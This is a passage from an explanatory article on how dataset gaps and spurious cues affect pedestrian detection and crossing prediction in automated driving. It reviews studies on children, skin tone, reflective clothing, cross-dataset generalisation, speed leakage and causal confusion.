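If each dataset supplied as many people as the researchers planned, these percentages amount to about 60 wheelchair users among 90,000 people. Some of the 60 may be repeats of the same person, because the software copied labels from one frame to the next in nuImages sequences.

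The mix of vehicles also varies by place. Small cars make up 8.6% of the car-type labels in KITTI but no more than 0.7% in BDD100K and nuImages, which were collected at least partly in the United States.

The share of children is less certain. Under the guidelines, annotators were to mark someone as a child only if this was clear, up to about age 12, so most teenagers probably count as adults. In every dataset, more people have an unknown age than are marked as children. The size limit also removes a larger share of children than of adults. A child two-thirds as tall as an adult must be at two-thirds of the distance to fill the same number of pixels. If people are spread evenly along a street, the limit keeps only two children for every three it would keep if they were adult-sized, so a measured share of 1% would correspond to a true share of about 1.5%. But children also account for only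 0.9% of the boxes around people in nuScenes, which has no such limit, so the limit is probably not the main reason for the low figures.

Fernández Llorca and colleagues call these groups extremely under-represented, but they did not count who was on the streets when the recordings were made. A recording of an office district at midday may show few children because few were there. The study is therefore strong evidence that examples of these groups are scarce, but weaker evidence that the groups were more common on the streets than in the recordings.

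### Datasets built around rare scenes

At road works, people may be where they normally would not, as when a worker in the carriageway turns a sign from "stop" to "slow". Ghosh, Tamburo and colleagues (2024) report in *ROADWork Dataset* that the driving dataset nuScenes contains only 19 sequences with road works. They collected 7,416 images of more than 5,000 work zones in 18 American cities and labelled workers, barriers, signs and other objects.

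They then tested detectors designed to find any object a user names. The better one scored 4.2 out of 100 on average precision, a measure that penalises both misses and false alarms. A conventional detector trained on the new images scored 30.4, which is much higher but still low. Newer general-purpose models may do better than those of 2024. Yoo and colleagues found that SAM3, a 2025 model that outlines objects in images, still failed on some regionally distinctive emergency vehicles, but they showed selected examples and did not measure how often it failed.

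Nearly all the ROADWork images show daytime and good weather, and about a third come from in and around Pittsburgh. The researchers found many of the images from elsewhere with software that included a traffic-cone detector trained on nuScenes, so work zones without cones may be under-represented.

Targeted collection can change the proportions substantially. *MicroVision* (2026) presents a dataset built to include e-scooters, with 5,091 bounding boxes around e-scooter riders and 17,032 around pedestrians. In each of the six older datasets, users of all personal mobility devices together make up less than half a percent of people.

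Geographic coverage is changing more slowly. According to Yoo and colleagues, a 2026 dataset from the chipmaker NVIDIA covers thousands of cities in 25 countries, but only in the United States and Europe. They also cite little-used datasets from India, Bangladesh and Vietnam. When they ran Alpamayo 1.5, a recent end-to-end driving model, on recordings from India and northern Europe, it misread traffic lights and gave priority to the wrong road users. These were also selected examples. Geographic gaps matter most for a model offered for use anywhere.

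### What companies disclose

The six datasets in the Joint Research Centre study are public and date from 2012 to 2020. Companies do not publish the composition of the data they train their own vehicles on, so outsiders cannot tell whether that data has the same gaps.

Waymo has disclosed more about the situations in its driving data than about the people. Xu and colleagues write that Waymo's logs span millions of miles and consist mostly of ordinary driving. For the public dataset, they give the mix of situations, road types and manoeuvres, and say that most segments come from three cities. They replaced the cities' names with letters "for confidential reasons", so an outsider cannot compare the people in the recordings with the people who live there.

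Waymo's private data could well contain many more examples of rare groups. The batch of 6.39 million miles is more than 40,000 times the distance driven to collect nuScenes. If the cars passed one wheelchair user every 100 miles, it would include about 64,000 encounters, although engineers would still have to find and label them. That much data makes a shortage of examples less likely, but it can still contain false associations between appearance, place and behaviour.

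## People the vehicle fails to detect

In published tests, pedestrian detectors consistently miss children more often than adults. Children are scarce in driving datasets, but they are also smaller than adults, and few of these tests can separate the two explanations. The evidence on skin tone is much weaker, and the most widely reported figure does not appear in the final version of the study it came from.

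### How a score becomes a detection

A detector proposes many candidate boxes for each image. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (Pathiraja, Liu and Senanayake, 2024) describes each candidate as a set of coordinates, a class such as "person", and a confidence score, which is the model's estimate of the probability that the box contains something of that class. The software then removes duplicates and discards candidates whose score is below a threshold. If a pedestrian's best box scores 0.45, the car detects her at a threshold of 0.4 but misses her at 0.5. With a lower threshold, the car detects more people but also mistakes more poles and bins for people.

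People whose appearance is rare in the training data tend to get lower scores. Training raises the score of regions that resemble the labelled people and lowers it for everything else. A wheelchair user has a head and shoulders like other pedestrians, but also a low outline with wheels, which in most recordings belongs to a bicycle or a pushchair. Thousands of examples could teach the model this exception, but a few dozen have little effect on the average error.

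An invented example shows how a modest difference in scores leads a detector to miss people. Suppose the scores, converted to log-odds, follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 2 (a score of 0.88) for most adults and on 1 (a score of 0.73) for wheelchair users.

| Threshold | Miss rate, most adults | Miss rate, wheelchair users |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| 0.50 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
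| 0.75 | 18.4% | 53.9% |

The model is the same in every row, but the gap grows from under 2 points to more than 35 as the threshold changes. A gap measured at one threshold is therefore weak evidence of the gap in a car that uses a different one.

Real detectors are sensitive to the threshold too. In *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) ran eight detectors on 194,909 pedestrians filmed in European cities. When they raised the threshold from 0 to 0.75, the miss rates of two of them rose sharply, from 7% to 61% for ALFNet and from 1.2% to 10.8% for Cascade R-CNN.

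Testers also need a rule for deciding whether a box has found the person. They usually compute intersection over union:

overlap = area shared by the predicted box and the labelled box / total area the two boxes cover

Most evaluations count a person as found when the predicted box and the labeled box overlap by at least 0.5, but some require 0.75. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If a predicted box is the right size but sits a fifth of its width too far to the left, the boxes share 0.8 of a box's area and together cover 1.2, so the overlap is 0.67. The person counts as found at the 0.5 threshold but as missed at 0.75.

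### Two studies from 2019

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (Brandão, 2019) compared 33 detection methods on a set of urban photographs. Brandão labelled the people in the test images as child or adult and as male or female. Twenty-seven of the methods, including the 24 best performers, missed children more often than adults. On average, the miss rate was about 4 percentage points higher for children, or 1.3 times the adult rate. Among the best 24, it was 7 points higher. The miss rate for women and girls was about 1 point higher than for men and boys, a difference that was not statistically significant.

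The test set had 589 people, about 41 (7%) of them children, so a gap of 4 points amounts to roughly two more missed children. The age gap passed a significance test, but the test measured whether the gap was consistent across methods, all of which were run on the same 41 or so children. Only two of the methods were deep networks, the kind of model that nearly all developers now use.

In *Predictive Inequity in Object Detection*, Wilson, Hoffman and Morgenstern (2019) studied skin tone in BDD100K, the American driving dataset. Crowd workers sorted pedestrians in the training images into lighter-skinned and darker-skinned groups using the Fitzpatrick scale, a dermatological classification of how skin reacts to sunlight. Workers disagreed so often about small figures that the researchers kept only people whose bounding boxes covered at least 10,000 pixels. That left 2,724 lighter-skinned and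 789 darker-skinned people, a ratio of about 3.5 to 1. The researchers labelled the validation images themselves and found 387 lighter-skinned and 100 darker-skinned people.

They then tested eight ready-made models on the validation images. With the strict overlap rule of 0.75, average precision was 67.1 for lighter-skinned people and 55.9 for darker-skinned people. With the looser rule of 0.5, the figures were 92.0 and 91.4. The detectors therefore found both groups about equally well but drew less accurate boxes around darker-skinned people. An inaccurate box can cause an error in the car's estimate of where someone is standing, which matters less than not detecting the person at all.

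Crowded or dark scenes could have explained the gap, so Wilson and colleagues checked both. When they removed everyone who was partly hidden, the gap under the strict rule grew slightly, from 11.2 points to 12.5. To check time of day, they used a model trained on BDD100K itself. In daylight it did 5.5 points better on lighter-skinned people, close to its overall gap of 6.3. At night it did better on darker-skinned people, but the night scenes included only 15 of them.

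They also tested whether the gap came from the way training averages errors. When they gave errors on darker-skinned people three times the normal weight, precision under the strict rule rose from 53.5 to 58.3 for that group and from 59.8 to 63.4 for lighter-skinned people, so the gap shrank only from 6.3 points to 5.1. Weights of 5 and 10 did no better. Reweighting makes existing examples count for more but adds no new people, poses or places, so the result doesn't rule out a shortage of examples as a cause.

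The 3.5 to 1 ratio also explains the 11-point gap less well than it first appears to, because it describes BDD100K, and the eight models with that gap were trained on MS COCO, a general collection of photographs whose mix of skin tones Pathiraja and colleagues describe as unknown. The model trained on BDD100K had a smaller gap. BDD100K's boxes also often include a person's umbrella or suitcase, while MS COCO's generally do not. If one group in the validation images carried more luggage, the eight models' boxes for that group would match the labels less well, regardless of skin tone.

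The validation set had 100 darker-skinned people, so the uncertainty was large. By Wilson and colleagues' cautious estimate, a precision figure for that group could be off by 17 points, and confirming a 5-point gap would take about 4,000 darker-skinned and 12,000 lighter-skinned people. They took some reassurance from seeing the gap in many models and training runs. Georgia Tech noted in its account of the work that they could not test the car industry's own models or training data.

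### What changed between a preprint and its final version

In August 2023, researchers at King's College London, Peking University and elsewhere released a preprint on eight deep-learning pedestrian detectors. Detection accuracy was almost 20 percentage points higher for adults than for children and just over 7.5 points higher for light-skinned people than for darker-skinned people, according to King's College London's *Driverless cars worse at detecting children and darker-skinned pedestrians say scientists* (2023). The university blamed training collections that contain more light-skinned people and said the skin-tone gap widened in poor light.

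The final version of *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports different results for skin tone than the earlier version. The detection gap between children and adults is 20.14 points, but light-skinned people are missed only 0.44 points more often than dark-skinned people, which is not a statistically significant difference.

Li and colleagues used 8,311 images from German, other European and American datasets. They labelled only people who were at least 50 pixels tall and almost fully visible, which gave 19,524 adults and 591 children. Two annotators agreed closely on who was a child, with kappa between 0.83 and 0.93. This is far above the Joint Research Centre's figure for age, but Li and colleagues' annotators had a simpler choice and did not label the smallest figures. The table gives the study's miss rates.

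| Detector | Adults | Children | Lighter skin | Darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOX | 12.6% | 42.5% | 5.2% | 3.8% |
| RetinaNet | 14.4% | 44.3% | 8.3% | 4.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 5.2% | 26.1% | 5.9% | 3.3% |
| Cascade R-CNN | 5.1% | 26.6% | 5.2% | 3.0% |
| ALFNet | 36.6% | 53.5% | 42.6% | 44.0% |
| CSP | 37.7% | 50.4% | 61.4% | 64.8% |
| MGAN | 33.6% | 46.5% | 52.9% | 54.9% |
| PRNet | 44.7% | 61.3% | 59.7% | 59.4% |
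| Average | 23.8% | 43.9% | 30.2% | 29.7% |

All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest adults, but it missed children about five times as often. A developer who chose a detector by its overall miss rate would probably still get a good one for children, since the two R-CNN models also missed the fewest children, but most of the people it still missed would belong to a small group. Brandão's best detector also missed children almost twice as often as adults, but it missed fewer children than the next-best method did.

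The average difference for skin tone combines differences in opposite directions. The four general-purpose detectors, at the top of the table, missed lighter-skinned people more often, and Li and colleagues found three of those differences significant. Three of the four detectors built specifically for pedestrians missed darker-skinned people more often, but those differences were not significant.

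The counts of 2,724 lighter-skinned and 789 darker-skinned people exactly match Wilson and colleagues' training labels, so the two studies evidently use the same skin-tone labels. Their findings are also compatible, because Li and colleagues counted a person as detected at an overlap of 0.5, and Wilson and colleagues also found almost no difference between skin-tone groups at that level.

In the final version, poor light no longer widens a gap against darker-skinned people. The average gap at night was 3.16 points in their favour, again not significant. At night, detectors missed 36.6% of women and girls and 33.2% of men and boys, and the difference was significant for six of the eight detectors. By day the rates were almost equal. Nearly all the night images of European streets come from a single dataset, so something about its streets or the clothes people wore may explain the difference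 between the sexes.

Like its skin-tone figure, the press release's explanation has not held up. Li and colleagues now attribute the age gap to the difficulty of detecting small objects. They checked for "data imbalance" by randomly removing up to 80% of the adults from the test set, and the gap for children remained. Because the detectors had already been trained, this shows only that the gap does not depend on the number of adults in the test set. It does not show whether training on more children would close the gap.

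### Newer detectors

No one seems to have published a repeat of the age comparison on detectors from 2025 or 2026. *LTV-YOLO* (2026), which presents a thermal-camera detector for young pedestrians, notes that traditional datasets lack age labels, which makes the comparison laborious to repeat.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues avoided hand labelling by studying posture, which software can compute from the marked positions of people's joints. Their eight detectors included three versions of YOLOv12, a general-purpose model from 2025. They found higher miss rates for people who had parallel legs or straight elbows, or who were side-on to the car. The side-on result is worrying because people crossing in front of a car are usually side-on to it.

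Rarity does not explain all of these failures. Side-on views make up 31% of the people in the test images, slightly more than views from behind, and straight elbows make up 75%. The detectors were trained on various other collections, but most people in those probably had straight elbows too. Detectors may miss a person standing straight with arms at the sides because that shape looks more like a post. Some appearances may be harder to recognise however many examples a model has seen.

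People are also harder to detect when their legs are hidden. Khoshkdahan and colleagues found that, with a threshold of 0.5, Cascade R-CNN's miss rate was 9.6 percentage points higher when a person's right knee was hidden than when it was visible. A parked car hides more of a child than of an adult, so tests that leave out partly hidden people probably understate how much more often detectors miss children than adults on a real street.

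### Small figures and dark streets

*Descriptor* (2026), which documents a set of thermal driving images from the sensor maker LYNRED, reports that a one-metre-tall child 50 metres away appears 16.5 pixels tall on one of its cameras and 23.3 on another. It also gives 50 metres as the distance at which a car travelling at 100 km/h must detect a pedestrian to have time to brake. Li and colleagues included only people at least 50 pixels tall in their tests.

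Tests of detection by skin tone are even less representative of pedestrians on the street. *An Integrated Roadside Sensing and Communication Framework for Vulnerable Road User Safety* (2026) reports that 83.2% of the pedestrians detected by a roadside camera had bounding boxes under 2,000 square pixels. Wilson and colleagues labelled skin tone only for pedestrians with boxes above 10,000 square pixels. Roadside cameras and car cameras have different views, but the comparison suggests that the skin-tone results apply mainly to people close to the car. There are few skin-tone labels for testing detection of people farther away.

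Pathiraja and colleagues used a driving simulator to control for some of these differences. They filled a virtual town with copies of one pedestrian at a time, using ten pedestrians who varied in sex, skin tone and body size, and tested each in clear air and in increasing fog. The detector, DETR, was trained on MS COCO. Sex and skin tone made little difference to its performance, but it detected child-sized figures less well. The largest gap between body sizes in recall, the share of people detected, was 9.45 percentage points in clear air. The gap fell to 4.95 points in the thickest fog because DETR did badly on everyone.

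The difference between body sizes disappeared for pedestrians close to the car. If the detector had missed children because it had seen too few in training, it should have had some trouble with them at close range as well. The result therefore favours children's smaller size in the image as the explanation, at least for this detector. However, the test used three simulated figures per body size, and the researchers classed people as near or far by the area of their bounding boxes, so a "near" child was by definition one who filled a large part of the image.

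Their tests on real photographs used FACET, a collection of 32,000 images with labels for skin tone. Across the whole collection, DETR found people with the lightest skin best and people with the darkest skin worst. When they left out images containing people of different skin tones, the result reversed, and DETR found darker-skinned people more often than lighter-skinned people. Lighter-skinned people had an advantage in well-lit photographs and almost none in dim ones, which counts against the idea that low light is to blame.

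Detectors miss more people in the dark. In Li and colleagues' tests, the average miss rate rose from 18.8% by day to 37.7% at night for adults, and from 41.3% to 63.2% for children. The gap between children and adults grew slightly in percentage points, but the ratio of their miss rates fell from 2.2 to 1.7. The European night dataset had only 68 children, so neither change deserves much weight.

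The effects of small size and scarcity in the training data are hard to separate, partly because small figures can themselves be scarce. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that the detectors it examined rarely proposed small boxes, and attributes this to the lack of small objects in their training data. A detector could therefore miss distant children because its training data contained too few people of any age who appeared small in the image. More pictures of children standing near the camera would not correct that fault in the data.

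### An experiment that would separate the causes

To find out how much scarcity matters, researchers would have to change the training data and hold the rest constant. They could train the same detector on four datasets with equal numbers of labelled people:

- few children and few distant adults
- many children and few distant adults
- few children and many distant adults
- many children and many distant adults

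Researchers would then test all four detectors on the same children, alongside adults matched to them in pixel height, contrast and how much of the body is hidden. If the training data has too few children, adding images of children should narrow the gap in detection between matched pairs. If it has too few small figures, adding images of distant adults should improve detection of children almost as much. If neither addition helps, the small images probably contain too little information, and a sharper camera would help more than new recordings.

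Researchers can match people by pixel height to find the cause of missed detections, but to test safety they need to compare people at equal distances. A one-metre child at 30 metres is as tall in the image as a 1.7-metre adult at 51 metres. A detector that detects both equally well will still find the adult much earlier as the car approaches, leaving less time to brake for the child.

The experiment would need a larger test set than the existing ones. Researchers would need about 1,100 children and as many matched adults to have an 80% chance of noticing a difference between miss rates of 20% and 25%. That is nearly twice as many children as appear in Li and colleagues' images. They would also have to train each version several times, as Wilson and colleagues did, because random variation between training runs can be as large as the effect.

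### Whether lidar changes the result

None of the tests above used lidar, so the size of any age gap in detection is unknown for cars that have it. Lidar supplies its own light, so darkness should affect it less than it affects a camera. Skin tone probably matters less too, although surfaces still differ in how much laser light they reflect.

A one-metre-tall child with the proportions of a 1.7-metre adult presents about a third of the adult's surface to a lidar sensor, and so returns about a third as many laser points at the same distance. A lidar detector also has to learn from labelled examples, and few of those in nuScenes, a dataset that includes lidar, show children. Brandão warned in 2019 that lidar data could be biased in the same way and called for research on it. Thermal cameras have the same limits. They work in the dark, but the child in LYNRED's example is still only about 20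 pixels tall.

A moving car also has repeated chances to detect someone, whereas most of these tests use single images. If a detector missed a child in 44% of images, and each miss were independent, it would miss the child in three consecutive images only 9% of the time. But consecutive images are far from independent, because a child half hidden behind a parked van in one frame is still half hidden a tenth of a second later.

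### Reflective clothing

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, found that automatic emergency braking can fail to detect pedestrians depending on what they wear. *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes the institute's night-time trials of the braking systems in a 2023 Honda CR-V, Mazda CX-5 and Subaru Forester. These cars have human drivers, but their braking systems also have to detect pedestrians.

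An adult-sized dummy crossed the track at a right angle while the car approached at 25 mph (about 40 km/h). The researchers dressed the dummy in black, in white, in a reflective jacket over black trousers, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints, like those on a road worker's outfit. The crossing was unlit, lit at 10 lux, or lit at 20 lux, which is the level US federal guidance recommends.

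The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of runs, and the Mazda hit it in 88%. The Subaru hit it once, after slowing by more than 80%. The table shows how much the Honda and the Mazda slowed on average with their low beams on.

| Clothing | Honda, no lighting | Honda, 10 lux | Honda, 20 lux | Mazda, no lighting | Mazda, 10 lux | Mazda, 20 lux |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0% | 9% | 39% | 30% | 31% | 84% |
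| White | 0% | 95% | 62% | 38% | 33% | 32% |
| Reflective jacket | 0% | 0% | 0% | 53% | 58% | 62% |
| Reflective strips | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At 20 lux, the Mazda slowed by 84% for a dummy in black but not at all for the same dummy with strips added. The car, road and lighting were the same, so the strips must have made the difference. Strips that help human drivers recognise a walking person appear to have prevented these two cars from responding to one.

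The trials do not establish why. The results would be consistent with a shortage of people in reflective strips in the training data, a camera overwhelmed by headlight glare, or a filter that engineers wrote to ignore bright reflections from road signs. The systems may also have detected the pedestrian without braking, since the trials measured braking rather than detection. IIHS calls the cause unclear, though the study's author, David Kidd, thinks the moving strips probably confused the sensors.

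The institute's standard test may also have contributed, since its dummies always wear black shirts and blue trousers. A manufacturer that tuned its braking system for that test would have had no reason to try reflective clothing. The Honda had earned the second-highest rating, "advanced", in the night-time version. To find out whether training data was responsible, Honda or Mazda would have to check whether the detector's scores drop when the strips appear, and whether they recover after the detector is trained on images of people wearing them.

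## Wrong forecasts of what people will do, and driving copied from recordings

After detecting a pedestrian at the kerb, a car has to forecast whether she will step into its path. Published models for this task score well on new clips from the dataset they were trained on and much worse on clips from another dataset. On one widely used dataset, their most useful input comes from the recording car's human driver, who had often noticed the pedestrian and started to slow down. That input would be missing in a driverless car.

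### What a crossing predictor takes in and puts out

A crossing predictor estimates the probability that one particular pedestrian will start to cross. In the usual set-up, which Lorenzo, Parra and Sotelo (2021) follow in *IntFormer*, the model receives 16 video frames covering about half a second. The clip ends one to two seconds before the person steps into the road or, if the person never crosses, one to two seconds before the last frame that shows them. A car at 40 km/h travels 11 to 22 metres in that time. The model can draw on four kinds of input:

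- images cropped to the pedestrian
- the coordinates of the box around the pedestrian in each frame
- the positions of the pedestrian's joints, which a separate program estimates
- the speed of the ego vehicle

It returns one probability for crossing and one for not crossing. Testers usually count a crossing probability above 0.5 as a prediction that the person will cross. The boxes come from the dataset's labels rather than a detector, so the published scores apply only to people the car has already found.

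*Diving Deeper Into Pedestrian Behavior Understanding* (2024) separates a pedestrian's decision to cross, the crossing itself, and the risk that it puts them in the ego vehicle's way. For example, a woman waiting at a red light has decided to cross but may stand there for another minute, while a man crossing a side street is in no danger from a car that will not enter it.

### JAAD and PIE

Most published predictors learn from two datasets made by the same research group. JAAD (Joint Attention in Autonomous Driving) consists of 346 short clips taken from more than 240 hours of driving, according to *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* (2025). Huang and colleagues say the driving took place in North York in Toronto, Kremenchuk and Lviv in Ukraine, Hamburg, and New York. PIE (Pedestrian Intention Estimation), the later dataset, contains six hours of continuous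 footage. Lorenzo, Parra Alonso and colleagues note in *CAPformer* (2021) that all of it was recorded in Toronto on a single clear day. A model trained only on PIE has no examples of people crossing in the rain or at night.

Researchers use JAAD in two versions. The smaller one covers only pedestrians whose behaviour the annotators labelled, many of them trying to cross, and the larger one adds everyone else visible in the clips. The counts below come from *Assessing Cross-dataset Generalization of Pedestrian Crossing Predictors* (Gesnouin, Pechberti and colleagues, 2022). The last column shows how often a program would be right if it always gave the more common answer.

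| Dataset | Pedestrians | Crossed | Accuracy of one fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| JAAD, behavioural subset | 648 | 402 (62%) | 62% ("will cross") |
| JAAD, all pedestrians | 2,580 | 490 (19%) | 81% ("will not cross") |
| PIE | 1,842 | 512 (28%) | 72% ("will not cross") |

Both JAAD rows cover the same streets. The share of people who cross falls from 62% to 19% only because the researchers counted different people, so neither figure is a good estimate of how often someone at a kerb steps into the road.

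### Why accuracy is misleading here

Trained models have sometimes done worse than giving the same answer every time. *Coupling Intent and Action for Pedestrian Crossing Behavior Prediction* (Yao, Atkins and colleagues, 2021) compared the two using PIE's intention labels, which record whether human observers thought a person wanted to cross. Always answering "will cross" was right in 82% of cases, while the model that PIE's makers had trained was right in 79%. The fixed answer also had a higher F1 score, 0.90 against 0.87. F1 combines the share of predicted crossings that were real with the share of real crossings that were predicted.

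A model can also learn to give the same answer every time. When Lorenzo and colleagues gave their network only the positions of the pedestrians' joints, it predicted PIE's crossing labels with 71.9% accuracy. But its F1 score was zero, so it did not correctly predict any crossings. It had evidently learned to answer "will not cross" for everyone. An engineer who saw only the accuracy might think it was a mediocre predictor, but in a car it would miss every person who crossed.

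For this reason researchers also report AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct alarms against false ones as the threshold varies. It has a simple interpretation:

AUC = share of all pairs of one crosser and one non-crosser in which the crosser gets the higher score (a tie counts as half)

Giving the same answer every time scores everyone equally, so its AUC is 0.50 however unbalanced the data are. The model from PIE's makers, which was less accurate than the fixed answer, had an AUC of 0.73, but its average score for people who intended to cross was only 0.06 higher than for people who did not. Yao and colleagues' model had an AUC of 0.83, and the difference between its average scores was 0.41.

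Accuracy has risen since then. *Multi-Context Fusion Transformer for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction in Urban Environments* (2025) reports 73.8% on the behavioural subset of JAAD, 93.3% on all of JAAD and 89.9% on PIE. If the test portions have roughly the same mix as the whole datasets, the model beats the fixed answer by about 12 points on both versions of JAAD. Most of the difference between 74% and 93% would then come from which pedestrians are included.

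AUC has a weakness too, because it summarizes performance across every possible threshold, while a car uses only one. A tester also needs the miss rate at that threshold for people who cross.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

Gesnouin and colleagues trained eleven predictors on each of the three sets in the table above and tested them on all three. They left out the ego vehicle's speed because only PIE has sensor readings of it. They also gave more weight to errors on whichever outcome was rarer, crossing or not crossing, to offset differences between the sets in the share of pedestrians who cross.

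Every model did worse when it was trained on PIE and tested on JAAD, or trained on JAAD and tested on PIE. Some did worse than random guessing weighted by how often each answer occurred. The one exception was that models trained on all of JAAD did well on its behavioural subset, which comes from the same clips.

The exact figures in the paper are for a milder test, in which the researchers trained three copies of a model, one on each set, and averaged their predictions. The table shows the results for I3D, a network designed to recognise actions in video.

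| Test set | AUC, trained on the same dataset | AUC, average of three copies | F1, trained on the same dataset | F1, average of three copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIE | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.49 |
| JAAD, behavioural subset | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| JAAD, all pedestrians | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.51 |

In each test, one of the three copies had trained on matching data, so the fall in AUC from 0.72 to 0.64 on PIE probably understates how much a single model's AUC would fall in an unfamiliar place. AUC rose on the behavioural subset, but it started barely above chance, and the copy trained on all of JAAD had learned from more pedestrians in the same places. Across all eleven models, the averaged predictions had AUCs between 0.50 and 0.78 on PIE and between 0.51 and 0.63 on the behavioural subset.

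A difference in the share of people who cross cannot by itself explain a drop in AUC. Raising everybody's log-odds of crossing by the same amount would leave the order of the scores, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. The models must have ranked people by cues that work less well in the other dataset. These could be spurious rules about places or clothing, or legitimate cues that are harder to see from a different camera or in smaller figures. The datasets are also small enough for chance to matter.

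The probabilities also become less reliable. Engineers can adjust a model's outputs after training so that its confidence matches how often it is right. With this adjustment, I3D's confidence was off by an average of 2 percentage points on PIE and 4 on all of JAAD. When the researchers averaged three adjusted copies, the errors grew to 6 and 14 points. A planner that slows the car whenever the predicted probability of crossing exceeds 60% would then slow too often in some places and too rarely in others.

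Landry and Akhloufi (2026) write in *TrajFusionNet+* that most papers train and test on the same dataset, which can inflate the reported performance. They instead train one model on JAAD and PIE together and test it on each separately. This shows whether a single model can handle both datasets, but not how it would perform in a city that neither covers.

### How the recorded driver gives away the answer

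On PIE, the most informative single input turns out to be the one that Gesnouin and colleagues left out. Lorenzo and colleagues trained their network on one kind of input at a time and on all four together:

| Input | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego vehicle's speed | 86.0% | 0.817 | 0.743 |
| Cropped images | 75.0% | 0.668 | 0.519 |
| Box coordinates | 73.9% | 0.571 | 0.287 |
| Joint positions | 71.9% | 0.500 | 0 |
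| All four | 82.3% | 0.821 | 0.722 |

The vehicle's speed alone gave higher accuracy than all four inputs together, although it contains no direct information about the pedestrian. It is the same for everyone in the frame, so it cannot distinguish a pedestrian who is about to step out from one who is standing nearby.

The human driver's reactions explain much of this. He sees the woman approach the zebra crossing and takes his foot off the accelerator, and a second later she crosses. From the recording, the model learns that a slowing car predicts a crossing, so it is partly copying a forecast the driver had already made. Researchers call this leakage, because the input contains information about the answer.

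Azarmi, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) examined the effect in *Feature Importance in Pedestrian Intention Prediction*. A model that received only the car's speed reached an AUC of 0.83 on PIE. They then tested five predictors with different designs on 892 pedestrians from the parts of PIE not used for training. Of these pedestrians, 258 (29%) crossed. Among the 216 recorded while the car was accelerating, only 17 (8%) crossed.

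Those 17 people most needed a correct forecast, and the five models recognised between 2 and 7 of them. In another 28 cases, the car was turning on a green light into a road that someone was crossing, and the models recognised between 21% and 46% of them. Both samples are small, but all five models missed most of the cases in each.

The log-odds arithmetic from the example of the dark coats shows how this can happen. Before the model takes speed into account, the log-odds of crossing are ln(258/634), or −0.90. For people in front of an accelerating car they are ln(17/199), or −2.46, so acceleration contributes −1.56. A pose cue that is right 80% of the time contributes 1.39, which is not enough to cancel it:

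- without speed: −0.90 + 1.39 = 0.49, or a 62% chance of crossing
- with an accelerating car: −2.46 + 1.39 = −1.07, or a 26% chance

This makes the same independence assumption as the coat example. The rule is reasonable in the recordings, where an accelerating car usually meant that an attentive driver had seen nobody about to cross. It becomes circular in a driverless car, which keeps its speed because it predicts that nobody will cross, and bases that prediction partly on having kept its speed.

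Azarmi and colleagues measured how much the models relied on speed by altering clips in which someone crossed in front of a slowing car. They replaced the speed readings with those from cars at constant speed and left the pedestrians' images, boxes and joints unchanged. AUC fell by 12.8%. When they made the opposite swap for people who did not cross, AUC fell by 7.8%.

Some of the link between speed and crossing is real, since pedestrians do step out because a car is slowing for them. But the recordings also include cases in which the driver slowed because the pedestrian was already on her way. A model trained only on slowing and crossing occurring together cannot distinguish the two kinds of case. Lorenzo and colleagues suggest a further explanation, that most crossings in PIE may take place at zebra crossings, where pedestrians and drivers behave in similar ways.

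### Why removing the speed input is not enough

Models can predict pedestrians' actions well without an explicit speed measurement. In *Is attention to bounding boxes all you need for pedestrian action prediction?*, Achaji, Moreau and colleagues (2021) reached 91% accuracy on the PIE dataset from bounding-box coordinates alone. Lorenzo and colleagues got 74% from the same kind of input, so accuracy depends a lot on how the model processes it.

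But the boxes also contain information about the car's speed. If a man stands still 25 metres ahead, a car at a steady 40 km/h covers 5.6 metres in half a second, and his box grows 29% taller. At 15 km/h, the car covers 2.1 metres and the box grows 9%. A model could therefore use the growth of the boxes to detect that the driver has slowed down, even without the speed reading. It is not known how much of the 91% comes from this.

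Azarmi and colleagues replaced speed with the rate at which the distance between car and pedestrian changes. The three models they tested did no better than before. Swapping values between slowing and steady cars lowered AUC by 6.9% instead of 12.8%, so the models still depended on the driver, but less than before.

Predictors from 2025 and 2026 still take the recording car's speed as an input. *Occlusion-Aware Diffusion Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction* uses it with the pedestrian's bounding boxes, and *Adaptive Cross-Modal Fusion with Sparse Attention for Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2026) describes PIE's detailed readings as a richer signal than JAAD's. Landry and Akhloufi's model first predicts the pedestrian's boxes and the car's speed over the next two seconds, then uses those predictions to predict whether the person will cross. On recorded data, predicting the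 car's speed partly means predicting when the driver will brake. This doesn't prove that the newer models depend on speed as heavily as the older ones did, but having speed as an input makes it possible.

### Driving learned by imitation

The general name for this fault is causal confusion, which means that a model treats an effect of an action, or something that merely accompanies it, as the cause. The term comes from research on imitation learning, in which a model learns to act by copying recorded experts. *Causal Confusion in Pedestrian Crossing Intention Prediction* (2025) applies it to models that predict whether a pedestrian will cross.

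*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the example of a car whose dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes. A model trained on recordings that show both the road and the dashboard can learn to brake whenever the light is on. It will match the recordings almost perfectly, because the light and the braking always go together. When the model drives, the light stays off until the model brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking. If an engineer covers the dashboard, the model has to learn to brake for a pedestrian in the road instead, so it can drive better with less information.

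They tested the idea with video games, among other tasks, by displaying the expert player's previous action on the screen. The imitating models predicted the expert's recorded moves about as well as before, or better, but they played much worse. An expert usually repeats the last action from one moment to the next, so copying the displayed action was an easy way to predict the recordings.

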